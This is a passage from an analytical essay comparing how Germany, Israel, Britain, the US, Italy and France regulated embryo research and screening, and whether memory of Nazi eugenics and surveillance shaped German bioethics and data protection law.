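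### Habermas's argument

Habermas quoted Rau's warning with some sympathy, but wanted reasons that people of any faith or none could accept. He did not think an early embryo had the full dignity of a person, so he could not rely on the principle behind the Embryo Protection Act. He asked instead what it would be like to grow up and learn that one's parents had designed one's genes to suit their own wishes. His first argument has four steps:

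1. To act as a responsible person, someone must be able to see herself as the sole author of her life.
2. Her upbringing does not prevent this. Parents raise a child largely by talking to her and giving reasons, so she can later examine what they wanted and reject it.
3. Parents who design her genes also act on a wish about what she should become, but she could never answer them and cannot undo what they did.
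4. If she rejects their wish, she must live with the knowledge that somebody else is co-author of her life.

Habermas did not claim that every designed child would suffer in this way. A girl whose parents chose musical talent for her might love music and make their ambition her own. But her parents cannot know that in advance, so their choice puts her freedom at risk.

His second argument concerns equality. People who treat one another as equals assume that nobody's dependence on another person is permanent in principle. A child outgrows her dependence on her parents, but a designed person can never change places with her designer. One could object that no child can beget her parents either, but Habermas answered that this dependence concerns only her existence, whereas a designer also decides what she is like.

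Both arguments allow treatment. A doctor may assume that a future patient would agree to be spared extreme suffering, but nobody can assume that the patient would agree to be given a talent for mathematics.

None of these premises refers to Germany or the Nazi period. Habermas wrote that how a nation deals with the crimes of a former regime depends on its own historical experience, whereas the treatment of human life before birth concerns how people everywhere understand themselves as human. The constitutional court's majority had reasoned almost the opposite way in 1975, using German experience to explain why Germany could differ from other democracies. After discussing his book in New York, Habermas attributed the Americans' relaxed attitude to their trust in science and to a liberal tradition of fearing the state more than private power. This explanation is closer to Jasanoff's idea of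 political culture than to collective memory.

Brown doubts that the argument works without history. He thinks it depends on fear of the future, and that in secular Germany the only plausible basis for that fear is the fear of repeating the past. This conflates whether the argument is sound with why Germans find it persuasive. Brown may well be right about why it persuades them. Habermas admitted that people might get used to being designed and say "so what?", so his case depends on readers who already feel uneasy. He also found it disconcerting that embryo testing involves distinguishing lives worth living from lives not worth living, a phrase that is not neutral to German readers.

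### The defenders of liberal eugenics

Nicholas Agar, whom Habermas quotes at length, holds that "the distinguishing mark of the new liberal eugenics is state neutrality." The old eugenicists wanted to produce citizens to a single design and would have abolished people's ordinary freedom to have children. Agar would extend that freedom by letting parents choose improvements according to their own values. If he is right, the comparison with Nazi eugenics fails, because the Nazi state took away the choice he wants to protect.

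Agar also argues that genes and environment matter about equally in making people what they are, so improving a child through either deserves similar scrutiny. The American lawyer John Robertson asks why parents may hire special tutors and send children to training camps but may not choose their genes. Habermas answers that a child can respond to a tutor. This is less convincing for very early training. A tennis champion whose parents drilled her from the age of four had no real chance to refuse and cannot get those years back. Habermas accepts the comparison and concludes that such drilling is wrong for the same reason as choosing a child's genes. His reply is consistent, but it means that the wrong is fixing another person's path irreversibly, which parents can do without altering genes.

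The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy doubted Habermas's psychological claim. Everyone's genes already depend on their parents' choice of partner, and it is hard to see why a designer's choice should damage a person's standing as an equal. Dieter Birnbacher added that a society used to designed children would probably accept them as equals, and that hardly anyone would regret a better memory or higher intelligence. Habermas replied that the harm lies in how the designed person sees herself, however well others treat her, and that even a brilliant memory can be a curse. The point about memory is weak, because a poor memory can be a curse too, and parents who leave it to chance know no more about the future than parents who design. His better point is that a designed person has somebody to blame. But once design is available, a child can also blame parents who declined it, as Habermas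 recognised. His argument therefore supports a general ban better than relying on parents to show restraint.

### Which part of Nazi eugenics is the fair comparison?

The Nazi state sterilised hundreds of thousands of people under the 1933 sterilisation law, according to IMEW, a German institute for ethics and disability. The programme combined coercion, a state plan for the population and a ranking of human lives. A present-day practice may share one of these features without the others.

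Agar defends enhancement without coercion. Softer pressure could return, since parents who refuse a common test may face accusations of neglect, as Habermas warned. That pressure deserves attention, but it is much less coercive than a court order for surgery.

There is also no state plan when parents buy a test privately. Public funding does involve the state, because officials must decide which conditions to pay for, but paying to prevent a disease need not be an attempt to change the population. On this point, the Nazi comparison fits Sloterdijk's speculation about the species better than it fits Agar's argument.

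The ranking of lives is the feature of Nazi eugenics that survives most clearly in embryo testing, because clinics have to prefer some embryos to others. Defenders reply that parents may avoid a disease without thinking less of people who have it. Critics such as Rau feared that disabled people would suffer from the judgment anyway. But if ranking were the main concern of German law, the law would be stricter on selecting embryos than on repairing them, since, as Habermas observed, safe gene therapy would spare doctors from weighing a disability against the life of a rejected embryo. German law instead allows selection against severe hereditary disease and punishes germline repair with up to five years in prison. The memory of Nazi ranking cannot explain why the law is stricter on repair, though concern about safety can.

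### Polygenic embryo screening

Polygenic screening is a practical test of these arguments, because companies already sell it. It estimates an embryo's disease risks from many small genetic effects, and it can also score embryos for height or intelligence. In 2023 the American company Orchid Health announced a version that uses AI. The screening gives only a probability, and Raz and colleagues stress that genetic scores leave out the environment a child will grow up in.

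The benefit of screening embryos depends on how well the score predicts and how many embryos there are. If the scores of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve, the best of three will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the couple's mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. A couple would therefore gain much less from screening at a clinic allowed to make only three embryos, even if screening were legal.

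Habermas's main argument applies awkwardly here, because nobody alters the child. If the parents had ignored the score, they would probably have had a different child, so the person born cannot say that they should have left her genes alone. Habermas faced the same problem when Ronald Dworkin raised the case of choosing a child's sex, and he answered that other people may object on behalf of someone who cannot. His rule about consent gives a clearer result, because only extreme suffering would justify a choice on the child's behalf. A moderately raised risk of diabetes does not meet that standard, and a low score for height certainly doesn't.

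Germany prohibits polygenic screening, and Israel has no explicit rules on it. The United States has little federal regulation, and clinics there mostly follow professional guidelines. Raz and colleagues add that fear of lawsuits may push American doctors to offer the newest tests. They trace German caution to the legacy of Nazi eugenics and to the legal protection of embryos. But most of the German objections they report rest on other grounds. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, called the method unproven and ethically problematic. German media worry about "designer babies", pressure on parents and the self-determination of future children, the last of which was Habermas's concern.

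Historical memory has even less to explain in public opinion. In an American survey cited by Raz and colleagues, about 72 per cent of respondents supported polygenic screening in principle, but only 30 per cent supported it for non-medical traits. They report that most Germans also accept embryo testing for serious disease and strongly oppose it for enhancement. The comparison is rough, but Americans and Germans seem to distinguish between medical and non-medical uses in about the same way, despite their countries' very different memories.

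German opposition may also be shallower than surveys suggest. In September 2003 the Federal Center for Political Education opened a shop called Chromosoma in Bremen as an experiment. It offered customers sparkling wine and a "book-a-baby" service for choosing a child's hair colour, eye colour and sex. The organisers expected disgust, but according to Brown, the response was overwhelmingly favourable. The visitors were not a representative sample of Germans, but their response suggests that people may not recall the history of eugenics when a seller presents selection as a lifestyle choice.

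### The Ethics Council and the push for embryo research

In October 2023, the Ethics Council's chair, Alena Buyx, told a research ministry conference that the Council had first supported embryo research in its 2019 opinion on germline editing. She argued that researchers needed such work to develop germline interventions against single-gene diseases. In 2021 the Leopoldina also called for legal embryo research, partly to judge the chances and risks of heritable editing. Biopolitical Times reports that it did so even though it found the need for such editing insufficiently justified and saw a danger of enhancement.

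These are medical arguments, and Bartram's case against them in Biopolitical Times hardly depends on history either. She fears a market in human eggs, unnecessary medical risks for the women who supply them, and research driven by commercial interests. She wants to keep the Embryo Protection Act and draws on the same feminist tradition as the German women's groups of the 1980s but, unlike them, never mentions the Nazi period.

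## Why did other countries draw different rules from eugenics and the Holocaust?

In Germany, the churches, several parties, legal habits and the memory of Nazi medicine all favoured a strict embryo law, so German evidence alone cannot separate their effects. Israel's embryo law, by contrast, is permissive even though Israelis remember the same crimes, and Italy passed a strict law without Germany's reasons. Neither case shows that memory was unimportant in Germany.

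### Israel

Between 2000 and 2003, two sociologists interviewed 30 genetic counsellors in Israel and 14 in Germany, and asked how they dealt with critics who called their work eugenic. Most of the Germans said Nazi eugenics should remain a constant reference for them. One said German counsellors leave decisions to the parents because of history. Most of the Israelis agreed people should remember Nazi eugenics, but saw little connection with their own work. One said counsellors served no state ideology and simply gave the public information.

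A separate survey of counsellors found a similar contrast. About 13 to 14 per cent of the Israelis, but at most 1 per cent of the Germans, agreed that an important goal of counselling is to reduce the number of harmful genes in the population. Israelis were six times as likely to think it socially irresponsible to knowingly give birth to a child with a serious genetic disorder. Most Germans, but only a minority of Israelis, thought that people with severe disabilities make society richer and more varied. Reducing the number of harmful genes is the closest of these views to the old eugenic aim, and even in Israel more than four in five counsellors did not endorse it.

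Researchers often explain the contrast between Germany and Israel by the lessons each society drew from the Holocaust. Many Germans draw a universal lesson, that every human life has equal value and nobody may rank lives or use them up. Someone who starts from this lesson will worry about a clinic that discards embryos. Many Israelis draw a particular lesson, that Jews were defenceless and must now be strong enough to survive as a people, which may lead them to welcome anything that helps Jewish families have healthy children. The Israeli geneticists Chemke and Steinberg made this connection in 1989, writing that the memory of the Holocaust had created "a strong desire for survival".

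The interviews support this explanation only in part. Few of the Israeli counsellors cited the Holocaust to defend genetic testing. They mostly kept the two subjects apart, as Israeli geneticists had done in the 1950s and 1960s. The particular lesson may have influenced Israeli thinking about defence and population without influencing medical practice. If so, Israel's rules are permissive more because Israelis drew no medical lesson from the Holocaust than because they drew a different one.

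The German counsellors' answers don't match German law very well either. Many concluded from the Nazi past that reproductive decisions should belong entirely to the individual, and the dissenting judges of 1975 had drawn a similar lesson. That lesson does little to justify a strict embryo law. But many of the same counsellors also valued a genetically varied society, which fits the restrictions better.

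Several German professionals called their own country's debate hypocritical. One thought that collective guilt made Germans anxious to seem better than Israelis or Americans, and that this blocked moral thought. Another said that Germans wanted prenatal diagnosis and legal abortion, "but please – don't let us talk about it". These comments are some of the best evidence for the sceptical view that appeals to the past are rhetoric, because the professionals were speaking anonymously about their own field. However, people who hide their opinions for fear of criticism are still responding to a collective memory that others enforce. A politician could vote for a strict law out of the same fear, without believing in it.

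The samples were small and uneven. The interviewers reached roughly 60 per cent of the about 50 genetic counsellors practising in Israel at the time, but only 7 per cent of the about 200 in Germany. They approached only Germans who worked within two hours' drive of Cologne, and interviewed them in English. One interviewer also told German counsellors about Israel's more permissive practice to get past formal expressions of national shame. That may have encouraged the remarks about hypocrisy. Interviews with counsellors also cannot show why legislators passed a law.

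Israeli law lets clinics look for an embryo that could become a tissue donor for a sick brother or sister, which German law prohibits. Disability groups in the two countries also took different positions. German organisations opposed public funding for the blood test that screens for Down's syndrome in pregnancy, while the head of an Israeli Down's syndrome association publicly asked the government to subsidise it. But in 2019 the committee that decides what German public health insurance covers approved coverage of the test in individual cases, whereas Israel left it out of its public health package because of the cost.

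Israel also had reasons for permissive rules that did not involve the Holocaust. According to *I6 passages*, Talmudic tradition regards an embryo in its first 40 days as mere water, so a five-day-old embryo in a dish has little moral status. But secular Israelis are just as permissive as religious ones. Successive governments have also wanted more Jewish births, and the state pays for IVF until a patient has two children in her current relationship. Mordechai Gur, a former health minister, said IVF was "still cheaper than a newcomer" as a way to enlarge the population. The conflict with the Palestinians would be enough to explain the wish for more Jewish births, though it could also be traced to the particular lesson.

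The two views came into conflict in 2003, when the Israeli stem cell line I6 went to Bonn University for nerve cell research and drew moral criticism. The Israeli ethicist Asa Kasher told the newspaper *Haaretz* that perhaps only the Jews of Israel could tell the Germans they were exaggerating. His remark shows that people can agree about Nazi crimes and still disagree about whether those crimes have any bearing on stem cell research.

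### Britain and the fourteenth day

Eugenics began in Britain, where Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. British eugenicists worried mainly that the poor would have more children than the classes above them. But Parliament never passed a sterilisation law, and the British remember Nazi medicine as the crime of a defeated enemy. Britain did not write a constitution in response to that crime, and no British court could strike down a statute for violating one.

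In 1982 the British government appointed a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended allowing scientists to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days. At about that age the primitive streak appears, a thickened line of cells that precedes the central nervous system. Most biologists thought that development had no sharp breaks, but *Trading Uncertainties* (Jasanoff, 2008) argues that the limit succeeded because it relied on something lay people could see and understand. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made the limit law and created an authority that licenses and monitors every IVF clinic and embryo research laboratory.

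Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in the same year. Its constitutional court had held in 1975 that the right to life begins by the fourteenth day at the latest. British legislators chose roughly the same point as the limit for permitted research, so biology evidently did not settle the matter in either country.

The British outcome was not certain either. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, and opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Britain came close to adopting a rule like Germany's, although it did not share Germany's national memory of Nazi crimes. British scientists had five more years to make their case, and Warnock, whom ministers and peers trusted, defended the research in the House of Lords.

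British rules can also be strict about consent. Jasanoff describes the case of Diane Blood, whose husband was dying of meningitis when doctors took sperm from him at her request. The authorities refused to let her use it in Britain because he had not consented, and in 1997 she won the right to take it to Belgium. The German Act also requires consent, but Britain adopted its rule without a memory of dictatorship, and ordinary medical ethics can explain the requirement in both countries.

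### The United States

More than 30 American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws in the twentieth century, and officials sterilised over 60,000 people under them. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927 and has never formally overruled that decision. The United States still lacks strict rules on reproductive technology, so a eugenic past is not enough to produce them.

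The United States has few federal rules on reproductive technology. Private clinics largely decide which embryo tests to offer and to whom, Jasanoff reports, and many advertise sex selection, which Germany's Embryo Protection Act forbids. State courts deal with disputes afterwards. In 1993 California's highest court ruled that a surrogate who had carried a couple's embryo was not the child's legal mother. In 2024 Alabama's supreme court held that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics suspended treatment until legislators protected them from lawsuits.

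American and German rules differ partly because the two countries' eugenics programmes ended differently. The Nazi state collapsed, Allied judges tried some of its doctors, and West Germans had to write a new constitution. American states abandoned sterilisation one at a time over several decades, and no change of regime forced them to explain it. Many victims were poor or lived in institutions, and they had no organisation to represent them. After 1945 Americans could also think of eugenics as something the Nazis had done. North Carolina, Virginia and California have since compensated survivors, but compensation concerns what the state did to its own citizens and has no obvious bearing on private clinics.

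The lesson that American institutions did take from sterilisation favoured freedom from the state. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising certain repeat offenders and described procreation as a basic civil right. The court cited that case in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision it overturned in 2022. Genetic counsellors also rebuilt their profession's reputation in the 1960s on the principle of informing patients without directing them. If Americans had remembered their sterilisation programmes vividly, they might therefore have become even more reluctant to regulate parents' choices. The American preference for markets would have led to much the same result, so it is hard to say how much this lesson contributed.

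Stem cell policy was an exception, because the United States and Germany reached similar compromises. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. A few months later, Germany also set a cut-off date, for imported stem cells. Both rules let scientists use cells from embryos that had already been destroyed without encouraging the destruction of more, although the German rule applied to all researchers and Bush's only to those who wanted federal money. German politicians had the Nazi past to consider, while Jasanoff attributes Bush's policy largely to his need for anti-abortion voters. A country evidently doesn't need Germany's historical memory to reach this kind of compromise.

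### Italy and France

Besides protecting embryos from the moment of fertilization, Italy's 2004 law banned embryo research and the use of donated eggs or sperm, and required clinics to create no more than three embryos and transfer them all together. Opponents forced a referendum the following year. Catholic bishops urged voters to stay at home, and about a quarter voted, short of the half needed for a valid result. The constitutional court later struck down the three-embryo limit, the ban on donors and, for couples at risk of passing on a serious disease, the ban on testing embryos.

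Italy had its own dictatorship and racial laws, but the Fascist government encouraged births and never adopted a sterilisation law like Germany's. Supporters of Italy's strict 2004 embryo law relied mainly on Catholic teaching about the embryo and the family, so such a law can arise without the reasons Germans usually give for theirs. Germany's law may still have had a different origin from Italy's, but strictness alone does not show that memory influenced a law.

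*I6 passages* gives France's Catholic tradition and its memory of Nazi rule as reasons for the country's protection of early human life. In 1983, a year after the first French IVF birth, President François Mitterrand created a national ethics committee. The committee called the embryo a "potential human person", a phrase chosen to avoid classing it as either a person or a mere bundle of cells. This left room for later change. France banned embryo research at first, began to allow exceptions with therapeutic aims in 2005, and moved in 2013 to authorisation of projects by a national agency. Since 2021, scientists who work on embryonic stem cells have only had to declare their research. France still forbids creating embryos for research.

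Since 1994 the French Civil Code has prohibited any eugenic practice that aims to organise the selection of persons. French politicians and campaigners also use the word "eugenics" readily. *The ethical landscape(s) of non-invasive prenatal testing in England, France and Germany* (Perrot and Horn, 2021) reviewed about 250 sources on the blood test for Down's syndrome, including parliamentary debates, newspapers and ethics reports. It found that the French invoked eugenics more openly than the Germans, and that strong accusations of eugenics were rare in England.

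References to eugenics were a poor guide to which countries would pay for the prenatal test. They were most prominent in France, yet France pays when earlier screening puts the chance of Down's syndrome between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 51, whereas England requires a chance of at least 1 in 150. Germany sets no number and considers each woman's situation. The people who spoke most strongly of eugenics in France included the Catholic Church in Paris and a foundation that campaigns against prenatal screening. Perrot and Horn conclude that the campaigning associations had no effect on policy.

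German critics preferred to speak of the dignity of the unborn child. Dignity is a constitutional term, and its use here, as in the German cabinet's 1988 report on embryo research, doesn't show whether the people who used it had the Nazi past in mind.

### Jasanoff's alternative: political culture

Jasanoff explains these national differences by political culture. In *Trading Uncertainties* she compares it to an unwritten constitution and concentrates on three parts of it:

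- how the state and the market divide responsibility for the risks of innovation;
- how governments obtain expert advice;
- what kind of public reasoning citizens expect before they believe an official claim, which she calls civic epistemology.

American officials treated biotechnology as products that existing laws and the market could handle. British officials regarded genetic modification as a new process that needed special supervision, partly because the National Health Service would have to care for people harmed by an innovation. In Germany, critics also feared an alliance between science, industry and government that might abuse its power, and legislators responded with firm statutory limits.

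This account covers both embryos and genetically modified crops, which gives it an advantage over the memory of eugenics.

Britain is harder to explain because it was among the most permissive countries in Europe on embryo research and among the most hostile to genetically modified crops. Jasanoff attributes the difference to trust in experts. Government advisers had said mad cow disease would not spread from cattle to people, but in 1996 it emerged that they were wrong and had concealed their uncertainty. Many Britons then rejected genetically modified food. The government set up a broader advisory commission, ran trials on farms and held a national debate called *GM Nation?* before approving one modified maize and refusing two other crops in 2004. The authority regulating embryo research kept the public's confidence throughout.

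Her theory explains the form of the British response very well. Ministers created new advisory bodies and ran tests that the public could follow, where Germans might have passed a detailed statute. It explains the hostility less well, since nothing in British political culture determined that food advisers would fail and embryo advisers would not. British scientists were already more cautious than Americans about modified crops before 1996, so the scandal was not the only cause, but it seems to have mattered a lot.

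The scandal is also an example of collective memory. Britons remembered a recent failure and concluded that official assurances about food need independent checking. The Food Standards Agency, set up in 2000, helped preserve that lesson. Its first leaders were an experienced scientist and a consumer representative. Memory therefore did affect British biotechnology policy, but it was the memory of a food scare, and the effect came within a few years.

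Bush's stem cell restrictions are another exception to Jasanoff's theory. She expects American policy to favour innovation, and she attributes the restrictions to electoral politics. That is plausible, but a theory that has to invoke a scandal in one country and a party coalition in another describes how governments regulate better than it predicts how strict they will be.

Jasanoff's account and the memory account overlap in the German case. She writes that Germans had to tame "recalcitrant memories of past abuses of science" while they learned to control biotechnology. *Borderlands of Life* (2020), which she wrote with Ingrid Metzler, compares the treatment of IVF embryos in the same three countries and traces the differences to each state's constitutional foundations, which in Germany include the Basic Law's response to Nazi rule. Political culture can explain the British and American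 rules without the memory of eugenics, but German political culture would be difficult to describe without that memory.

### Why Germany and Britain stayed outside the Oviedo Convention

The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe's *Embryo/Fœtus*, it forbids the creation of human embryos for research and requires adequate protection for embryos wherever national law permits research on them. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that 31 states had ratified it by November 2025. Germany and Britain had not signed it. Commentators often say that Germans found the treaty too weak and the British found it too strict.

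The German part of this explanation is well documented, but the dispute was mainly about patients. Article 17 allows research on people who cannot consent, such as young children or patients with advanced dementia, even if it will not benefit them directly. According to the government's account in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schutz einwilligungsunfähiger Menschen bei Forschungsvorhaben* (1998), the research must be expected to help others of the same age or with the same illness, and must be impossible to do with people who can consent. It may involve only minimal risk, such as that of taking a saliva sample. A legal representative must agree, and researchers must respect any sign of refusal from the patient.

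These safeguards did not satisfy the critics. Görlitzer (2016), a journalist for a magazine critical of biomedicine, reports that about two million people signed protests against the convention in the 1990s. The German Medical Assembly also objected. The parallel with Nazi experiments on people who could not refuse is much closer here than it is for embryos. The members of parliament who questioned the government spoke of Germany's justified sensitivity on the subject.

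Yet signing would not have required Germany to weaken its laws. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bio-Medizin-Konvention und fremdnützige Eingriffe an einwilligungsunfähigen Menschen* (1997) records the government's view that German law already met or exceeded the treaty's standards, and that Article 27 would let Germany keep stricter rules. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* reports that most ethicists and legal experts reject the critics' more sweeping objections. Germany therefore lost little by not signing, and its refusal was largely a statement of principle.

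Germans also pursued this principle in international talks, and Ernst Benda's career shows how much the spread of a historical lesson can depend on a few well-placed people. Benda had signed the 1975 abortion judgment and chaired the commission on IVF. In July 1997 he joined the German delegation to talks on a UNESCO declaration about the human genome, and the delegation successfully pressed for stronger rights for people unable to consent.

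The evidence that Britain stayed out of the treaty because of embryo research is weaker. The health minister Melanie Johnson told Parliament that the government still had to settle domestic policy on several of the issues (Hansard, 2004). A later answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, mentioned the treaty's complexity and the powers of the devolved administrations. Neither answer mentioned embryos. British law does conflict with the treaty, because it allows scientists to create embryos for research under licence. But the treaty lets a state enter a reservation where its existing law is less strict, as Denmark and Norway did over bone marrow donation by children. Britain could probably have done the same for embryos.

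Other countries' decisions on whether to join the Oviedo Convention do not consistently match their historical memory or the strictness of their rules. Austria and Ireland, which have restrictive traditions, never signed, and neither did liberal Belgium. Italy signed in 1997 but has not ratified, while France ratified in 2011. Staying outside the convention does not necessarily mean that a country has permissive rules. Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* points out that Germany and Britain both ban heritable genome editing in national law.

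### Six countries compared

The table gives the most plausible reading for each country. The entries for Germany rest on the most evidence, and the American lesson is the least certain.

| Country | Remembered event | Lesson | Carrier | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Nazi medicine and the Holocaust | Nobody may rank human lives or use them merely as a means | Constitutional court, expert commission, disability and women's movements | Ban on embryo research; embryo testing only for severe hereditary disease or to prevent miscarriage or stillbirth |
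| Israel | The Holocaust | The Jewish people must survive; little direct application to genetics | Governments that promote births; most geneticists keep the Holocaust apart from their work | Research on spare embryos; state funding for IVF and embryo testing |
| Britain | Mad cow disease, for crops; no comparable memory for embryos | Official assurances about food need independent checking | Food Standards Agency and new advisory bodies | Embryo research for 14 days under licence; case-by-case approval of modified crops |
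| United States | State sterilisation programmes, which few people remember | The state should leave reproduction to individuals | Courts and genetic counsellors | Little federal control of fertility clinics |
| Italy | Fascism, with no clear role in the embryo debate | None evident | None for memory; the Catholic Church promoted its own doctrine | Strict law of 2004, which the constitutional court later loosened |
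| France | Nazi eugenics | Society must not organise the selection of persons | National ethics committee and Catholic groups | Initial ban on embryo research, then gradual loosening |

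## Did memory of dictatorship create Germany's privacy law?

The German memory most relevant to AI is of states that kept files on their people. The Nazi government used censuses and residents' registers to identify Jews, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept records on millions of citizens. A common account is that these experiences taught Germans to fear state databases, which led to their strict data protection law. This is plausible, but the dates do not fit it well. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *40 Years of the German Privacy Movement* (2024) gives an activist's version of the account. It raises the question of what a modern dictatorship could do with AI and big data, and the foundation's chapter list runs from the Nazi censuses of 1933 and 1939 to a Constitutional Court ruling of 1983.

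### Data protection before the protests

In 1970 the state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law. Its government was moving the files of state and local offices onto shared computers, and the law was a response to this, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*. It covered the computer files of public bodies and created an independent commissioner to supervise them. It also gave the state parliament and local councils a right to information from the new systems. Legislators feared that the executive would otherwise know far more than they did, a concern about the balance of power between institutions that had little to do with persecution.

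A federal law followed in January 1977 and took effect a year later. *"Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted"* (Frohman, 2012) traces the first push for privacy legislation to a plan for a national population register. The government wanted to turn local paper registers into one computerised system and give every resident an identification number. Planners hoped the system would help them forecast the need for schools and health services, and the police and intelligence agencies soon wanted to use it to find people. A committee of the federal parliament rejected the number in 1976.

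Some opponents of the register may well have thought of the Nazis. But Frohman notes that mainly experts in government and universities were aware of the privacy laws of the 1970s, so a general public fear of databases cannot explain those laws. Experts also coined the phrase "informational self-determination", which later became the name of a constitutional right. Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues introduced it in a 1971 report, according to BvD (2023), the professional association of German data protection officers.

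### The census boycott

Public fear began with the census planned for April 1983. Both chambers of parliament had approved it unanimously a year earlier, after arguing mainly about the cost. About 600,000 enumerators were to ask every household about matters including religion, work, journeys and heating, and local authorities could use some of the answers to correct their registers of residents. In September 1982 a pacifist group made the first call for a boycott, because it objected to answering questions from a government that would not say where its nuclear missiles were. Few people responded, but by early 1983 a national movement had formed. In a survey for the interior ministry that autumn, 45 per cent of all respondents and about 31 per cent of Christian Democrat supporters disagreed that everyone should complete the form.

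The boycotters did cite the Nazi past. During the protests, the historians Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth wrote *Die restlose Erfassung*, which argued that censuses and other registration methods had been central to Nazi racial policy. The book was very influential, but it appeared in 1984, after the court had ruled. Later historians have questioned how much the 1939 census contributed to the persecution of Austrian Jews, because its data were largely out of date before officials finished processing them.

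Frohman accepts that the memory of Nazism shaped the boycott, but thinks computers and the growth of the planning state mattered more. The protesters complained of being "digitised", "networked" and turned into "transparent citizens". They also had recent reasons to distrust the West German authorities, who had investigated the political loyalty of applicants for government jobs since the early 1970s. In 1972 the federal police had also introduced a computer system that linked the records of the state police forces. The census drew comparisons with George Orwell's *1984* as well. When the Greens called for a boycott of the rescheduled census in 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can't Count on Citizenry at Census Time* described their objections in terms of Orwell and Big Brother.

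The protest also faded while the memory of the Nazis remained. By 1987 the boycotters had Aly and Roth's book to draw on, and more than 40 per cent of citizens still worried about the security of their data. Yet outright refusal largely failed, as the civil liberties group Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit* concedes. The 2011 census went ahead without major disruption, and Goldberg and Valentiner's *Digitale Transformationen am Beispiel des Zensus* reports that the 2022 count passed largely quietly. Both relied heavily on linking existing registers, which the judges in 1983 had considered a decisive step towards cataloguing the whole person. The most likely reasons for the calm are the safeguards the court had imposed and people's growing familiarity with computers.

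### What the court decided in 1983

The court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start. The judges said in their order (Humanistische Union, *Einstweilige Anordnung gegen das Volkszählungsgesetz*) that they could not tell without a full examination whether storing the answers on computers would itself violate basic rights. They gave their final ruling on 15 December.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) starts from human dignity (Article 1 of the Basic Law) and the right to develop one's personality freely (Article 2). Earlier rulings had derived from these articles a right to decide what to reveal about one's own life. The judges argued that computers put this right at new risk because an office could now store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other files into a profile.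 The person had no adequate way to check the profile's accuracy or control its use.

The judges then reasoned that people may change their behaviour when they cannot tell what others know about them. Someone who suspects that the authorities record unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. Someone who expects them to register her at a demonstration may stay at home, and so give up her freedom of assembly. This also harms society, because democracy depends on citizens who are willing to take part. The judges concluded that individuals must have the power, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data, which they called the right to informational self-determination. Under this argument, a database can do harm even if no official ever misuses it.

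Parliament may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, if a clear statute sets out the purpose and the authorities collect no more than they need. The state has more latitude when it collects statistics, because nobody can foresee every use of a census. The judges therefore accepted nearly all the questions. They struck down the clauses that let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers and let statistical offices pass identifiable data to other authorities. They also demanded practical safeguards, such as keeping enumerators away from their own neighbourhoods.

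freiheitsfoo's *Das Volkszählungsurteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 15. Dezember 1983* (2013), a complete German text of the judgment from a privacy group, contains no reference to the Nazi period, even where the judges summarise the complaints. The omission is clearest in the passage on religion. The Nazi census of 1933 had counted Jews by religious affiliation, and the one in 1939 asked about Jewish grandparents. In 1983 the judges upheld a compulsory question about membership of a religious community. To show that such questions were normal practice, they cited the Weimar Republic and the Federal Republic, and passed over the years between. They had a legal reason to do so, since a dictatorship's habits are no precedent for a democracy. But if they had wanted to warn against Nazi registration, this was the obvious place. They did warn that some questions could stigmatise people as,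 for example, mentally ill or "asocial", and the Nazis had sent people they called asocial to concentration camps. They drew no connection, however, and Germans still used the word in ordinary speech.

Ernst Benda and Helmut Simon both signed the 1983 census ruling, which does not mention Nazi crimes. They had drawn opposite lessons from those crimes in the 1975 abortion case, so a general reluctance to mention the subject is unlikely to explain their silence. Memory may still have influenced the ruling indirectly, through the Basic Law. The judges relied on a 1969 decision that registering and cataloguing a person's whole personality would violate human dignity, and the drafters had put dignity first in the constitution because of the Nazi state.

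### What the Stasi files added

The Stasi files were opened too late to have prompted Germany's privacy law. East Germans began occupying Stasi offices in December 1989, and parliament passed an act on the files in December 1991. When people started reading their own files in January 1992, Hesse's privacy law was already 21 years old. West Germans had known that the Stasi existed and spied on them, but only the files revealed how thoroughly it had watched East Germans.

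The Stasi files gave the court's reasoning extensive evidence that it had lacked. In 1983 the judges had described how people might behave if they could not know what the state recorded about them. Many East Germans had lived with that uncertainty for decades, and some now learned that friends, colleagues or spouses had informed on them. The Stasi kept most of its records on paper, so the harm the judges feared from computers could evidently occur without them.

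Opening the Stasi's files also brought two lessons of the dictatorship into conflict: that its victims should know the truth, and that nobody should circulate what spies collect. Under data protection principles, an authority should normally delete personal data it has gathered illegally, but deleting these files would have destroyed the victims' chance to learn what had happened. Parliament kept the files, let people read their own and learn the names of informants, and restricted access to files about others. In 2002 a federal court blocked the release of material on the former chancellor Helmut Kohl without his consent.

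All five new eastern states wrote a right to data protection into their constitutions in 1992 and 1993. The western state of North Rhine-Westphalia had done so in 1978, but adoption by all five eastern states suggests that memory of the Stasi strengthened support for the right. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court limited police use of data-analysis software, applying the right to informational self-determination it had recognised in 1983.

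### Computers, Sweden and two new democracies

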